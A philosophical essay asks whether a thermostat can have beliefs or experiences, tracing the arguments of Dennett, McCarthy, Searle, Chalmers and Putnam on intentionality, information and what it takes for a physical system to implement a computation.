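The intentional stance predicts people's behaviour nearly all the time. It also works for clams, if we suppose that they stay shut until they are convinced the danger has passed, and for thermostats, if we suppose that they turn off the boiler once they believe the room is warm enough. Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. He thinks that trying to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it handy to treat that way would be endless or arbitrary.

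The obvious objection to the intentional strategy is that it works on everything. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett later accused Searle of reviving this argument. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no new power to predict.

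Another objection to that answer is that an engineer can predict a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, so the thermostat might be a believer for its owner but not for the engineer. The philosopher Robert Nozick extended the objection to people by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They would not need to ascribe beliefs to people, so it would seem to follow that people are not really believers either.

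Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone chooses to look for it. They could predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's finger as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they would not see what those movements have in common with the countless other ways he could have placed the order with the same effect on the market. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

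This is a good defence of human beliefs, but it does less for the thermostat. The design stance already captures the pattern that a physicist might miss, which is that a metal strip and an electronic sensor can both keep a room at 20°C. McCarthy had made much the same point about this pattern. Someone who knows that the device is meant to start the furnace at 19°C learns nothing more from hearing that it believes the room is cold. The thermostat only just meets the standard that ruled out the lectern, and it has so little behaviour that it is hard to see how anyone could predict it "voluminously".

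The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter standard. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he considers an animal that looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just that range of behaviour, so the cases are united only by the fact that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. He calls this the unity condition. A simple thermostat appears to fail it. The same strip closes the same contact every time the thermostat starts the furnace, so a single mechanical explanation covers everything the supposed belief would explain.

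### Giving the thermostat eyes and ears

Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case of an intentional system as could hold anyone's attention for more than a moment. "Going along with the gag", he grants it about half a dozen beliefs, including some about whether the boiler is on, which McCarthy had refused it. He then takes most of this back, because the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Connected to other equipment, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. On his account, then, it really believes only that some unspecified thing is too F or too G, and that if it wants the thing to be more F, it should do K.

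Dennett then improves the device step by step. He gives it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. He gives it some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. He also has it choose a fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Its internal states now have to interact in much more complicated ways. One state may follow from several others and lead to several more.

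With each addition, fewer interpretations fit. A device that recognises shivering people and shops for heating oil couldn't be used to control the speed of a train without being rebuilt. If someone moved it to unfamiliar surroundings, it would detect the change and alter its state in response. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though Dennett says that there is never only one in principle. At that point we say that the device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in, because we can't imagine any other setting in which it would work.

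Facts about the thermostat's surroundings are still needed to settle what its belief is about. Dennett says the original thermostat's belief was about the boiler connected to it, and he thinks surroundings also help settle what people's beliefs are about. Hilary Putnam had imagined Twin Earth, a planet that differs from ours only in ways a visitor could not detect. On Dennett's view, a person's thoughts are about the boiler in his own cellar, rather than its double on Twin Earth, because of where he lives and not because of anything in his head.

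Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into something that really represents the world. The simple device has a minimal representation, the improved one a richer one, and people are at the far end of the series. He may well be right about the middle, where any sharp line would look arbitrary, but a gradual change can still connect two very different things. Nobody can say at which minute day turns into night, yet it doesn't follow that noon is slightly dark. To show that the plain thermostat has a little of what people have, Dennett also needs his claim that predictive success is all there is to belief, which Searle rejects.

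### A vending machine goes to Panama

Searle's supporters could say that even the improved device has only derived intentionality, while people have intrinsic intentionality. In the mid-1980s Dennett attacked this distinction with an example about a vending machine.

The machine's coin detector was built in the United States to accept quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the detector into a state that Dennett calls Q. Sometimes a metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into state Q, and people say that it has made a mistake. This is a mistake because the designers and owners want quarters and not slugs, rather than because of anything in the mechanism.

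Suppose someone ships the detector to Panama, where quarter-balboas struck between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as American quarters, because American mints made them from the same stock. The detector works as it did before. But if the local soft-drink company chose it because it detects quarter-balboas, the same state now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and an American quarter counts as a slug. If the detector had reached Panama by accident, its first response there would have meant nothing, at least until someone recognized what it could be used for.

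Searle could accept all of this, since he would call it an ordinary case of derived intentionality. The dispute begins when Dennett says that the same rules apply to people. Suppose that Twin Earth has schmorses, animals that only a biologist with special equipment could tell from horses. A man named Jones goes there without knowing it and sees a schmorse. Dennett thinks that once we have described Jones's history, his surroundings and what he can distinguish, there may be no further fact about whether he has the false belief that he is looking at a horse or the true belief that he is looking at a schmorse.

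Many people will feel sure they know what they mean by "horse", and they may conclude that minds differ from vending machines. Dennett meant his next example to shake that confidence.

### The robot and the sleeper

Suppose someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can only do so by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for more than four hundred years, and the sleeper can't count on distant descendants to provide them. A fixed installation couldn't move out of the way if someone decided to build a road through it. So the sleeper designs a large robot to carry the capsule, find energy and move away from danger.

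Since the sleeper will be unconscious throughout, the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have built similar robots, so it must also be able to compete with them and form alliances. It will need to monitor its own states and will probably be able to report on them. It may take up projects that last a century, some of which may turn out badly. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon the sleeper.

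If everything an artifact means derives from its designer, then all of this robot's apparent plans and beliefs derive from the sleeper. Dennett points out that people are in a similar position, drawing on Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines that natural selection has built to carry genes into the future. Genes can't respond quickly to events, so their survival depends on bodies and brains that can. But people may come to pursue other goals, as they do when they choose not to have children. If having been designed to protect something else makes the robot's intentionality derived, human intentionality is derived too.

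Opponents of the argument have two options. They can accept that an artifact could have thoughts of its own, as the philosopher Fred Dretske did for a robot given time to learn from its surroundings. Or they can deny that natural selection designs anything in the relevant sense.

Searle's view of biological function commits him to the second. In a passage that Dennett quotes in his review, Searle says that in functional explanations "the only norms are in us and exist only from our point of view". Natural selection has no purposes to pass on, so although it caused people to have minds, it did not give those minds their meaning. On this view, the robot's meaning derives from the sleeper, whose own meaning does not derive from anything else.

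Dennett agrees that selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he thinks it can still favour a feature for one reason rather than another. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, and this would have been true even if no biologist had ever studied them. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett discusses an 1868 critic's complaint that, according to Darwin, one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks this is exactly what Darwin discovered. He concludes that the chain of derived meaning ends in a process that itself means nothing.

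Searle and Dennett could agree on every event in the history of the heart and still disagree about whether that history gives the heart a purpose. Dennett seems to have the stronger argument about why hearts exist, but Searle is right that this alone does not show how a thought gets its content from a process that has none. Dennett also says that when two accounts of what natural selection favoured a feature for are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is correct. He extends this to what people mean by their own thoughts, and many people will find that position unacceptable.

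Even if he is right about all this, his argument supports attributing beliefs to the robot much more than to the thermostat. It shows at most that having a designer does not disqualify a thing from having beliefs, and the main reason to doubt that a plain thermostat has beliefs is that it does so little.

### Belief without experience

McCarthy and Dennett both defended ascriptions of belief, and neither claimed that a thermostat feels anything. McCarthy includes consciousness among the qualities one might ascribe to a machine, but he explains awareness as belief in certain sentences and self-awareness as belief in sentences about oneself. On this account, a thermostat that believes the room is too cold would be aware that it is too cold. Calling it aware only restates the ascription of belief and leaves Nagel's question open.

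Dennett writes in his review of Searle that consciousness is "an advanced or derived mental phenomenon" and not the foundation of intentionality. Searle holds the reverse, that nothing has beliefs unless it can be conscious. If Dennett is right, something could have beliefs without having any experience, and a thermostat might be an example. Dennett also denies that experience has a private side that a complete study from the outside would miss, so he would expect such a study to show what, if anything, a thermostat feels. The intentional stance alone could not show this, because if we say the thermostat believes the room is cold, we predict the same click of the contact whether it feels cold or feels nothing.

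## Chalmers: what it might be like to be a thermostat

Chalmers asked whether a thermostat has experiences in two discussions, and in the earlier one he was partly joking. The philosopher Dan Lloyd had proposed connectionist networks, made of simple linked units loosely modelled on neurons, as models of consciousness. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers thought it faint-hearted to stop there. He reasoned that if a network with five units can serve as a model of consciousness, we should also learn something from one with a single unit, which is much like a thermostat. Each takes an input, transforms it quickly and produces an output.

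Chalmers then applied Lloyd's standards to the thermostat. Lloyd, whose examples included NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, wanted a model to draw roughly the distinctions in its world that people draw in theirs. A thermostat distinguishes hot from cold, which is the most prominent distinction in the world of temperature. Lloyd also wanted a network to hold several pieces of information in the same units at once. A thermostat can't do this, so Chalmers offered a two-unit "superthermostat". He then decided that even this was unnecessary, reasoning that a traumatised creature that could feel only hot and cold would still feel something.

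At this point Chalmers wrote that either Lloyd had found something deep or something had gone badly wrong, and that there was some truth in both. He thought Lloyd's approach showed how hard it is to say what kind of processing experience requires. Dogs and cats probably have experiences, though they can't report them, and people can experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about them. Living things need complexity to adapt and reproduce, but it is hard to find a similar role for complexity in experience. The essential features of human colour vision seem to be that the system distinguishes colours and can use the differences to control behaviour, and very simple devices do something similar.

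Lloyd conceded that NETtalk has no experience and is only a model of it. Chalmers found this harder to believe than the claim that NETtalk is conscious, because a model has to explain something, and studying the network doesn't show why there is any experience at all. Adding units would help explain what the system can do, but not why experience exists.

### Why Chalmers wanted new laws

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers takes this gap seriously and asks readers to imagine a world with the same particles, fields and forces as ours in which nobody experiences anything. He thinks the laws of nature rule out such a world, but he finds no contradiction in it, whereas a physically identical world without rocks makes no sense. He concludes that the physical facts alone don't determine the facts about experience, and that further laws must connect the two. He calls this view naturalistic dualism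 because it makes experience non-physical but subject to natural laws.

Searle (1997), in *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, objected that one can also imagine a world with different laws in which pigs fly, and nobody concludes that flying is non-physical. Chalmers answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that a world with flying pigs would have extra matter in the air, so it would not be physically identical to ours. Searle replied that if consciousness is a physical feature of brains, removing it changes the physical world too. Chalmers responded on his website that he had held fixed only the facts and laws of microphysics, from which one can work out where the pigs are but not whether anyone is conscious. So they disagree about whether the laws by which brains cause consciousness are an addition to physics. This matters for the thermostat because some of Chalmers's arguments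 depend on experience being fundamental.

### Information in switches and in colours

Chalmers proposes that if there are basic laws linking matter and experience, they apply to information, since such laws must apply to something simple. An information space, in his sense, is an abstract set of states together with the differences between them. The simplest useful one has two states, which we can label 0 and 1 or anything else, because each state is defined only by its difference from the other.

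A space can be richer in two ways. Its states can stand in more complicated relations, as points on a line do, where some lie between others and some are closer together than others. Chalmers calls this relational structure. Each state can also have parts, as a string of ten binary digits does. He calls this combinatorial structure. The space of such strings is a product of ten two-state spaces, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

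A physical object realises one of these spaces when its physical states differ in their effects along some causal pathway. This is Bateson's difference that makes a difference, the rule that gives Chalmers's light switch two states and a thermostat three. Writing e(x) for the effect on the light when the switch is in position x, two positions x and y realise the same information state when

$$e(x) = e(y).$$

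If a dimmer replaces the switch, the effects form a continuum, and so do the information states. A compact disc has indefinitely many physical states, but a large mark on its reverse side doesn't affect the player, so it doesn't change the disc's information state. Chalmers gives no precise test for when a system realises an information space, and leaves that to whoever works out the theory in detail.

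Chalmers finds information in experience by looking at how experiences resemble and differ from one another, not at their effects. Simple colour experiences vary along three dimensions, so a particular experience of red is one point in a three-dimensional space. An experience of a whole picture also has combinatorial structure, with a colour at each place in the visual field.

### The double-aspect principle

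The three-dimensional space of colours turns up in the brain too. Chalmers admitted that nobody knew exactly how neurons encode it. But people can say that one colour is darker than another, and they can match samples, so something in the visual system must differ in the corresponding ways. He suggests that this double appearance of the same space is the key to how matter and experience are connected, and puts the idea as a principle with two parts:

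- Whenever there is an experience, it realises an information state that the brain also realises physically.
- For at least some physically realised information spaces, whenever a system is in one of their states, there is an experience that realises the same state.

According to Chalmers's double-aspect principle, at least some information spaces have both a physical and a phenomenal aspect. We can't apply this restricted version to thermostats until someone specifies which spaces qualify. In the unrestricted version, all information spaces have both aspects, so a thermostat has experiences.

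Chalmers's main argument for giving information this role comes from what people say about experience. When someone looks at a red patch, three kinds of cell in the eye reduce the mixture of wavelengths to a few quantities. The parts of the brain that produce speech have access only to a position in the space of colours, not to the wavelengths or the details of neurons firing. If we ask how red differs from green, the person can say only that they are just different. Chalmers thinks this could explain in purely physical terms why people call experience immediate and indescribable. Even a being with no experience would talk this way. If information explains why people judge that they have experiences, it would be a strange coincidence for the experiences themselves to depend on something else.

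This is a good reason to connect experience with information in creatures that make such judgments. It doesn't apply to the thermostat, which makes no judgments about its own states, so there is no coincidence to explain. The argument therefore supports a principle restricted to such creatures at least as well as an unrestricted one.

### Three states, three experiences

If the unrestricted principle is true, a thermostat that controls both heating and cooling has three different experiences, one for each information state along its pathway to the machinery. Chalmers expects them to be as simple as the information. He compares them to a visual field that is all black, all white or all grey, but says even this is far too rich, since it gives the thermostat's experience the dimensions of a visual field. We probably can't imagine the experiences any better than a blind person can imagine sight.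 We can know only that there are three of them and that they differ.

Applying this to a household thermostat has some odd results. If the room warms from 20°C to 24°C while nothing is running, the experience doesn't change, because the warming has no effect on the machinery. At 19.5°C there are two possible experiences, depending on whether the room is cooling down or the furnace is heating it. The experiences would follow what the device is doing, and the temperature only loosely. There is also no reason why the heating state should feel either cold or warm. There are six ways to pair three states with three experiences, and if the states merely differ from one another, their structure doesn't favour any of the six. Chalmers lists a similar problem among his open questions, since the colours people experience could apparently have been inverted.

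He also doesn't know whether a thermostat would experience anything while it stays in one state. Neurons, by contrast, fire constantly, and he has an intuition that experience requires some activity. But he suspects there may be no basic physical difference between active and passive causation.

A thermostat with experiences would still have no thoughts, concepts, intelligence or self-awareness, because these require much more complex organisation. Chalmers thinks people resist the idea that a thermostat has experiences partly because they imagine all of these coming along with experience. He asks us to imagine just an unarticulated "flash" of experience. He mentions McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs, but only in an endnote.

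### From people to slugs to thermostats

To make this seem less crazy, Chalmers starts with people and works downwards. There isn't much reason to doubt that dogs are conscious, or even mice. A mouse may have little sense of self, but it can distinguish many things by sight, and the natural guess is that each distinction comes with a difference in its experience. Lizards, fish and slugs make fewer distinctions and presumably have simpler experiences. If experience stopped somewhere along this series while perception was still fairly complex, either rich experience would vanish suddenly, or experience would shrink faster than perception, leaving some animals with experience much simpler than their perception. Chalmers finds both unlikely. He expects experience to be simplest where perception is simplest, and a thermostat seems to do what a slug does, but with only one or two distinctions.

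The series is persuasive as far as the slug. Mice, fish and slugs are related and all have nervous systems, so each step between them leaves much unchanged. The step to a thermostat changes nearly everything. Someone could accept that experience varies with perception in every animal but deny that a metal strip perceives anything. Experience and perception would then end at the same point in the series, and neither outcome that Chalmers finds unlikely would occur.

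Chalmers could reply that by perception he means only making distinctions that guide action, which the strip does. But human brains make many such distinctions unconsciously, so it is less natural to extend the guess about the mouse to every such distinction. A similar descent from elephants to bacteria passes through simpler and simpler living things, and nobody expects it to end in a thermostat that is slightly alive. Chalmers would say this is because we know which functions make something alive, but not which, if any, make something conscious. That is true, and it means we don't know where experience stops. He doesn't claim to have shown that it never stops, only that this is as natural as any other possibility.

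Chalmers also finds it odd to suppose that a system with n elements has no experience while one with n + 1 elements has some. Baldness doesn't raise this problem, because "bald" is vague, and once we know how many hairs a man has there is nothing further to discover. He thinks experience is much less plausibly indeterminate in this way, especially if facts about experience are additional to facts about the elements. So experience would have to begin at some exact point. Any such point seems arbitrary, and a theory that puts experience in the simplest systems doesn't have to choose one.

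Searle also holds that a creature either has some consciousness or has none, and in his review he writes of the powers that get brains over a threshold. He therefore seems to accept the kind of sudden beginning that Chalmers finds odd. It may not be odd if experience depends on a particular arrangement, because one more part could complete that arrangement. An arch stands only when its last stone is in place, and nobody thinks this is because of the number of stones. Chalmers could answer that ordinary physics explains why the arch stands, whereas a basic law of experience would have to explicitly include the special arrangement.

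The unrestricted principle also has a boundary, between one state and two. If a thermostat's contacts rust solid, every position of the strip has the same effect, so only one state is left and presumably the experience stops. This boundary is less arbitrary than one between 4,000 elements and 4,001. But contacts rust gradually. They may stick on some nights and not others, and it may then be unclear whether the device still has more than one state. If so, it would also be unclear whether the device has experience, which is the result Chalmers wanted to avoid. To avoid it here, he would need the exact definition of physical realisation that he put off.

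Chalmers's last positive argument depends on his dualism more than the others do. The other fundamental properties we know about, such as mass and charge, occur throughout the universe, even in very simple systems. If experience is fundamental too, it would be strange for it to appear only late in the universe's history and in a few complex systems, though Chalmers grants that this would not be a contradiction. Searle thinks consciousness is a biological process like digestion, so he has no reason to expect it to be common.

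Even a dualist might point out that this argument doesn't single out thermostats. Charge is everywhere because electrons and protons have it, but many objects have no net charge. Similarly, every electron could have experiences without the thermostat as a whole having any. Chalmers draws a related distinction for rocks, which have information states because they expand and contract. He would rather say that a rock contains systems with experiences than that it has experiences itself. He thinks the thermostat is different because we pick it out as an information-processing system, with one standard information space. That makes it easier to say which experiences are the thermostat's, but it's not clear why a basic law of nature should depend on how people pick things out.

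### No room and no subject

A thermostat contains a strip, a contact and perhaps a magnet, with no apparent room for an experience, but Chalmers answers that the same is true of brains. If facts about experience don't follow from physical facts, nobody will find experience by examining a mechanism, however closely. People may feel that they understand thermostats too well to need consciousness in the explanation, but he thinks they won't need it to explain brains either once they understand brains equally well. He gives much the same answer to the objection that one can build a thermostat without putting any consciousness in.

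This deals with the complaint but gives no evidence that thermostats have experiences. The cases also differ, because there is good evidence that brains and experience are connected, even if nobody can see why, and no comparable evidence about metal strips. As Searle said in The New York Review of Books, an anaesthetic or a blow to the head makes people unconscious, and they recover when the right brain processes start again.

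Another objection is that there is nobody in a thermostat to have the experiences. Chalmers replies that there is nobody inside a brain either, and that the subject is the whole system, or something that stands to it as a person stands to a brain. We say that a person has experiences, not that a brain does, and he thinks it is similarly loose to say that a thermostat has experiences, when strictly they are associated with it. This seems a fair answer to someone looking for a small observer inside the device, but it explains less about what it would mean for a single flash of experience to belong to anyone.

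### Something short of experience

Chalmers also considers the possibility that simple systems have something less than experience. More basic properties, which he calls protophenomenal, may make up experiences when they combine in the right way. A thermostat might have only these properties, and so a sort of protoexperience. He thinks this may seem a little less crazy than full experience, but it introduces properties that nobody understands.

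It would also weaken his point about n + 1 elements. If experience can build up gradually from something that isn't yet experience, a theory can avoid choosing an exact starting point without attributing experience to thermostats. There might then be nothing it is like to be a thermostat, even if it has the ingredients of experience.

Physicists describe mass and charge by their possible values and their effects, which leaves open what has those values. Drawing on Bertrand Russell, Chalmers suggests that experiential or protoexperiential properties might also be the inner nature of physical things, an idea he sums up by calling experience "information from the inside".

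On this view, every electron in the thermostat would have such a property, and it is hard to see how so many tiny properties would give the device three simple experiences. Human experience raises the same difficulty, since it seems smooth and unified rather than like a jagged collection of microscopic parts. Chalmers considers three solutions. Larger systems might have experiential properties of their own, but these seem redundant if the particles already have theirs. The small properties might combine according to the information they carry jointly rather than their arrangement in space, which would suit the thermostat well, though he admits this is hard to understand. Or extra laws might connect the two levels, which would make the theory less elegant. Chalmers calls the problem the hardest for any view like Russell's and leaves it open.

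### Too many experiences

Most of the information processing in a human brain is unconscious, which looks like a counterexample to the unrestricted principle. Chalmers replies that this processing might come with experiences that belong to some other subject. A single neuron might have experiences much as a thermostat does, and the person would have no more access to them than to other people's experiences. Asking the person could neither refute nor confirm this. He expects nothing more than a flat structure of bits from a compact disc player, and he sees no reason to think any experience in his stomach would amount to a mind.

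Chalmers is more troubled by how easily information spaces multiply. If we trace a slightly different pathway, or divide up the effects slightly differently, we get a different space. A person's brain might then support several nearly identical streams of experience. The same problem would arise for a thermostat with a needle and dial, because its two pathways give it two different spaces. Searle remarks in his review that one can even get a person to watch a thermometer and turn the furnace on and off. On the unrestricted principle, this arrangement would apparently involve both the person's own experience and the much simpler experiences of a thermostat.

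So Chalmers looks for ways to restrict the principle. In people, the information that corresponds to experience is the information directly available for controlling behaviour as a whole. But this is too vague for a basic law, and we can apply it only after picking out a person or a brain. He also considers whether information may have to be amplified, so that small differences have large effects, and whether more amplification may mean more intense experience, but he points out that plenty of amplified information doesn't seem to be conscious. A thermostat would meet this condition, because a slight movement of its strip starts a furnace, and taken literally the suggestion implies that a thermostat in an office block might have more intense experiences than one in a bedroom.

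He also wonders whether only certain kinds of causation count, perhaps those that are active or in some sense natural. Such a restriction might keep experiences from multiplying enormously, but it would probably still allow a very wide range of systems to have them. His intuition is that there may well be some restriction, but that thermostats might satisfy it anyway. He finds many overlapping experiences in one brain harder to accept than experience in a simple device.

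### What Chalmers endorsed

Searle read this as a commitment to panpsychism, the view that everything in the universe is conscious. He listed the stomach, the Milky Way and various systems in any stone among the things Chalmers would have to call conscious. He compared Chalmers to someone who works out that 2 + 2 = 7 and decides that perhaps it does.

In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Chalmers said that he had only explored panpsychism and was agnostic about it. Searle called this astonishing. He argued that, according to the book, consciousness arises from information and everything contains information, so everything must be conscious. He also asked why Chalmers had written a whole section on what it is like to be a thermostat if he didn't support the idea. Chalmers replied on his website that Searle had missed the words "at least some" in the double-aspect principle. In the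 section on thermostats, Chalmers works out the consequences of the principle without that restriction, and he considers the restricted version on later pages.

Chalmers is right about the wording. Searle's own review quotes the passage about experience in rocks and electrons, in which Chalmers says this follows "if the unrestricted double-aspect principle is correct". Searle also quotes the remark that thermostats are no different from brains. In the book, Chalmers is replying to people who think they understand thermostats so well that they don't need consciousness to explain them, not comparing thermostats and brains in general. Still, Searle's impression is understandable, because Chalmers gives several arguments for the unrestricted version, says that it can grow surprisingly satisfying, and challenges anyone who finds conscious thermostats crazy to say what they lack.

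They also disagreed about what Chalmers had called "strangely beautiful". Searle thought it was a universe made up of little bits of consciousness, but Chalmers was describing a universe of pure information, with nothing underneath that has the information. On his website, Chalmers rejects the pure-information view because a universe must have some nature of its own. In the book, he raises that objection but keeps the view as a fallback in case the Russellian view fails.

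Chalmers is much more confident of naturalistic dualism than of panpsychism, which he considers very much an open question. In another passage from 1996, which Closer to Truth's *Chalmers's Panpsychism* reprints, he is unsure whether panpsychism is true but finds it "not too crazy to be acceptable". He also doubts the information theory as a whole, and ends the chapter by saying that the key to a fundamental theory more likely than not lies elsewhere. So the argument for the thermostat's three experiences starts from a theory that Chalmers himself thinks is probably wrong, and depends on a form of it that he doesn't commit himself to.

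Searle also objected that information of any specific kind exists only relative to someone who interprets it. This objection would count against the restricted principle as well. Chalmers answered that what information a system realises is an objective fact.

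## Does a thermostat carry information if nobody interprets it?

Searle first made his objection about computers in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), seven years before he applied it to Chalmers. He asked what fact about a brain could make it a computer, and concluded that there was none.

### The wall and the word processor

Alan Turing defined computation in terms of simple operations on 0s and 1s. A home computer contains no actual 0s and 1s, only something that people can treat as 0s and 1s, such as two levels of voltage. Cogs, water pipes or an arrangement of cats, mice and cheese that Ned Block had described would also work. Searle concluded that one can treat almost anything this way. He said that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because the molecules in it were moving in some pattern with the same formal structure as the program, and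 that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs.

Searle thought a stricter definition of computation, one that required the right causal relations between a program's states, would probably exclude the wall. He did not consider the wall example his best argument. In a conference paper, Preston distinguishes that example from what Searle called the really deep problem, which is that being a 0 is not a physical property like mass. A voltage is a 0 only because somebody assigns 0 to it, and a stricter definition of computation would not change that.

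In a letter to The New York Review of Books the same year, Searle wrote that if "Is the brain a computer?" means "Can we describe it in computational terms?", the answer is yes, but it is also yes for beer cans. If the question means something more, he argued, nobody has given it a clear sense. He objected to the idea that the brain uses its states as symbols, as people use the states of an office computer. He asked "Who is doing the using?" and suspected his opponents of imagining a little man inside the head. The biologist John Maynard Smith, whose book review had prompted the letter, answered that being describable in computational terms doesn't make something a computer. A digestive tract, for example, can be simulated on a computer, but nobody can use it to simulate the weather.

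### A thermostat to whom?

In *'Consciousness and the Philosophers'* (Chalmers and Searle 1997), an exchange about Chalmers's book, Searle applied the point to functions and information in general. Something is a thermostat, he wrote, "only to someone who can interpret it or use it as such". Tree rings are information about a tree's age only to someone who can read them. Without interpreters, everything has information in it, so information can't explain why brains in particular are conscious. Chalmers therefore seems to have to choose between specific information, which depends on observers, and information that exists without observers but explains nothing.

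In his review of the book, Searle had already said that "thermostat" doesn't name a type of physical object. His own thermostat was a metal strip, but others use expanding mercury to complete a circuit, and one could pay a person to watch a thermometer and work the furnace. There is therefore nothing to look for in thermostats as a class that might cause consciousness.

Searle is right that thermostats have no material in common, but this doesn't make them depend on interpretation. Arsenic and snake venom have little in common chemically, and either would kill a mouse even if nobody were there to interpret it as a poison. In 1990 Searle said that we define thermostats and carburettors by their physical effects, which is why nobody claims that a carburettor could be made out of pigeons. He was contrasting them with computers, so this is hard to reconcile with his 1997 claim, unless he meant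 two different things by "thermostat". A strip that closes a circuit at 19°C does so whether or not anyone has a use for it. On Searle's view of functions, it has the function of controlling temperature only because somebody assigned it that function. His 1997 claim that thermostats depend on interpretation is therefore plausible for the strip's function, but not for its physical behaviour, which is all that Chalmers's notion of information requires.

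Searle returned to the subject after reviewing a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi in October 2014. In their exchange of letters in the New York Review of Books, Searle contrasted the observer-independent information in his own conscious mind with the derivative information in books, computers and temperature gauges. He said both kinds depend on conscious minds. He had already made a similar objection to the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi. Floridi answered that dividing everything into the relative and the absolute is too crude. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, but it isn't a matter of opinion, since sand is never food. He thought a train timetable was similar, because it needs both the right kind of message and the right kind of receiver.

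In his reply, Searle did not address the example, which shows that something can be relative to a receiver without being relative to an interpreter. A furnace is a receiver of a sort, and the thermostat's contact makes a difference to it without anyone interpreting anything. But a cow starves without grass, whereas nothing goes well or badly for a furnace. Floridi also thought that today's devices understand nothing, so he would not say that a closed contact tells the furnace the room is cold.

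### A rock on the shelf

Searle never said which molecules in his wall corresponded to which parts of Wordstar. In 1988, Hilary Putnam had argued in more detail that any ordinary object, such as a rock, goes through the states of any simple machine. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, examined Putnam's argument step by step, and a thermostat is simple enough to try the argument on.

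Take the thermostat that starts heating at 19°C and stops at 20°C, and starts cooling at 25°C and stops at 24°C. It takes five readings over a day: 22°C, 19°C, 21°C, 25°C and 23°C. In response it does nothing, heats, does nothing, cools and does nothing. A rock sits on a shelf beside it. The rock's exact physical state never quite repeats, because radiation and other influences keep changing it. Call its states at the five readings r₁ to r₅, and group them like this:

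$$\text{nothing} = \{r_1, r_3, r_5\}, \quad \text{heating} = \{r_2\}, \quad \text{cooling} = \{r_4\}.$$

Under this mapping, the rock has gone through the same sequence of states as the thermostat. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) adds that someone who knew such a mapping could in principle connect a monitor to a rock and display the right output. But they would have to know what the thermostat did before they could write the mapping.

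The trouble comes with temperatures that did not occur. This table gives the thermostat's next state for each present state and each new reading:

| Present state | 19°C or below | Between 19°C and 20°C | 20°C to 24°C | Between 24°C and 25°C | 25°C or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Heating | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Cooling |
| Heating | Heating | Heating | Nothing | Nothing | Cooling |
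| Cooling | Heating | Nothing | Nothing | Cooling | Cooling |

Only four of these fifteen entries applied that day after the first reading. If the second reading had been 22°C instead of 19°C, the thermostat would still have done nothing. The rock would have been in a state outside r₁ to r₅, which the mapping doesn't assign to any group. The mapping fits only one day in the rock's history, while the table also covers days that never happened.

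Chalmers makes this a condition. Suppose a machine has a rule that input I in state S leads to a new state S′ and an output O. A physical system implements the machine if there is a mapping f from its physical states, inputs and outputs to those of the machine, such that for every rule, if

$$f(s) = S \quad \text{and} \quad f(i) = I,$$

then being in state s and receiving input i reliably causes the system to enter a state s′ and produce an output o for which

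$$f(s') = S' \quad \text{and} \quad f(o) = O.$$

This must hold even for rules that are never used. The transitions must also be reliable, and the rock's are not. If a cat had knocked the rock off the shelf after the first reading, r₂ would not have followed r₁.

If the rock keeps no trace of its earlier temperatures, its states can't be grouped to match the thermostat's, even if someone works out the rock's state at every temperature that might have occurred and assigns each one to a group by hand. At 19.5°C, the thermostat may be heating or doing nothing, depending on which threshold the room crossed last. The rock would be in the same state either way, and that state can't belong to two groups.

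A rock that kept a trace of every past temperature would avoid this problem. Chalmers admits that such records cause trouble for his own conditions. A device that always prints 0, if it also has a complete record of its inputs and a dial that stays wherever it is set, counts as implementing a machine that tests whether numbers are prime and prints 0 whatever the result. By the same reasoning, a pen that draws the room's temperature on a roll of paper has the thermostat's three internal states, because the line on the paper determines what the thermostat would be doing, and the pen lacks only the output to the furnace.

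### Complicated machines and simple ones

To exclude such cases, Chalmers turns to machines whose states have many parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another in the way the rules require. For a machine with a thousand parts, each with ten possible values, Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states has the right causal relations at less than one in

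$$(10^{1000})^{10^{1000}}.$$

Searle's wall is therefore extremely unlikely to be running Wordstar. Some false implementations still satisfy the conditions, but every part of them has to keep a record of everything. One with three parts would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after a hundred steps. Chalmers wanted to exclude these too, perhaps by requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he left the details for later.

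Chalmers's reply to Searle is much weaker for thermostats than for brains. By the arithmetic behind his estimate, the chance that an arbitrary system implements a three-state machine with no inputs is one in 3³, or 27. Including the five ranges of temperature makes it one in 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, but that number is still tiny compared with the one in his estimate. He also accepts that every system implements a one-state machine and that most implement a two-state one.

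Causal conditions may not be enough even for complicated systems. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), if any mapping between a physical system's states and a program's states is allowed, then under minimal conditions every neural network implements every algorithm. Something must therefore distinguish the legitimate mappings from the rest.

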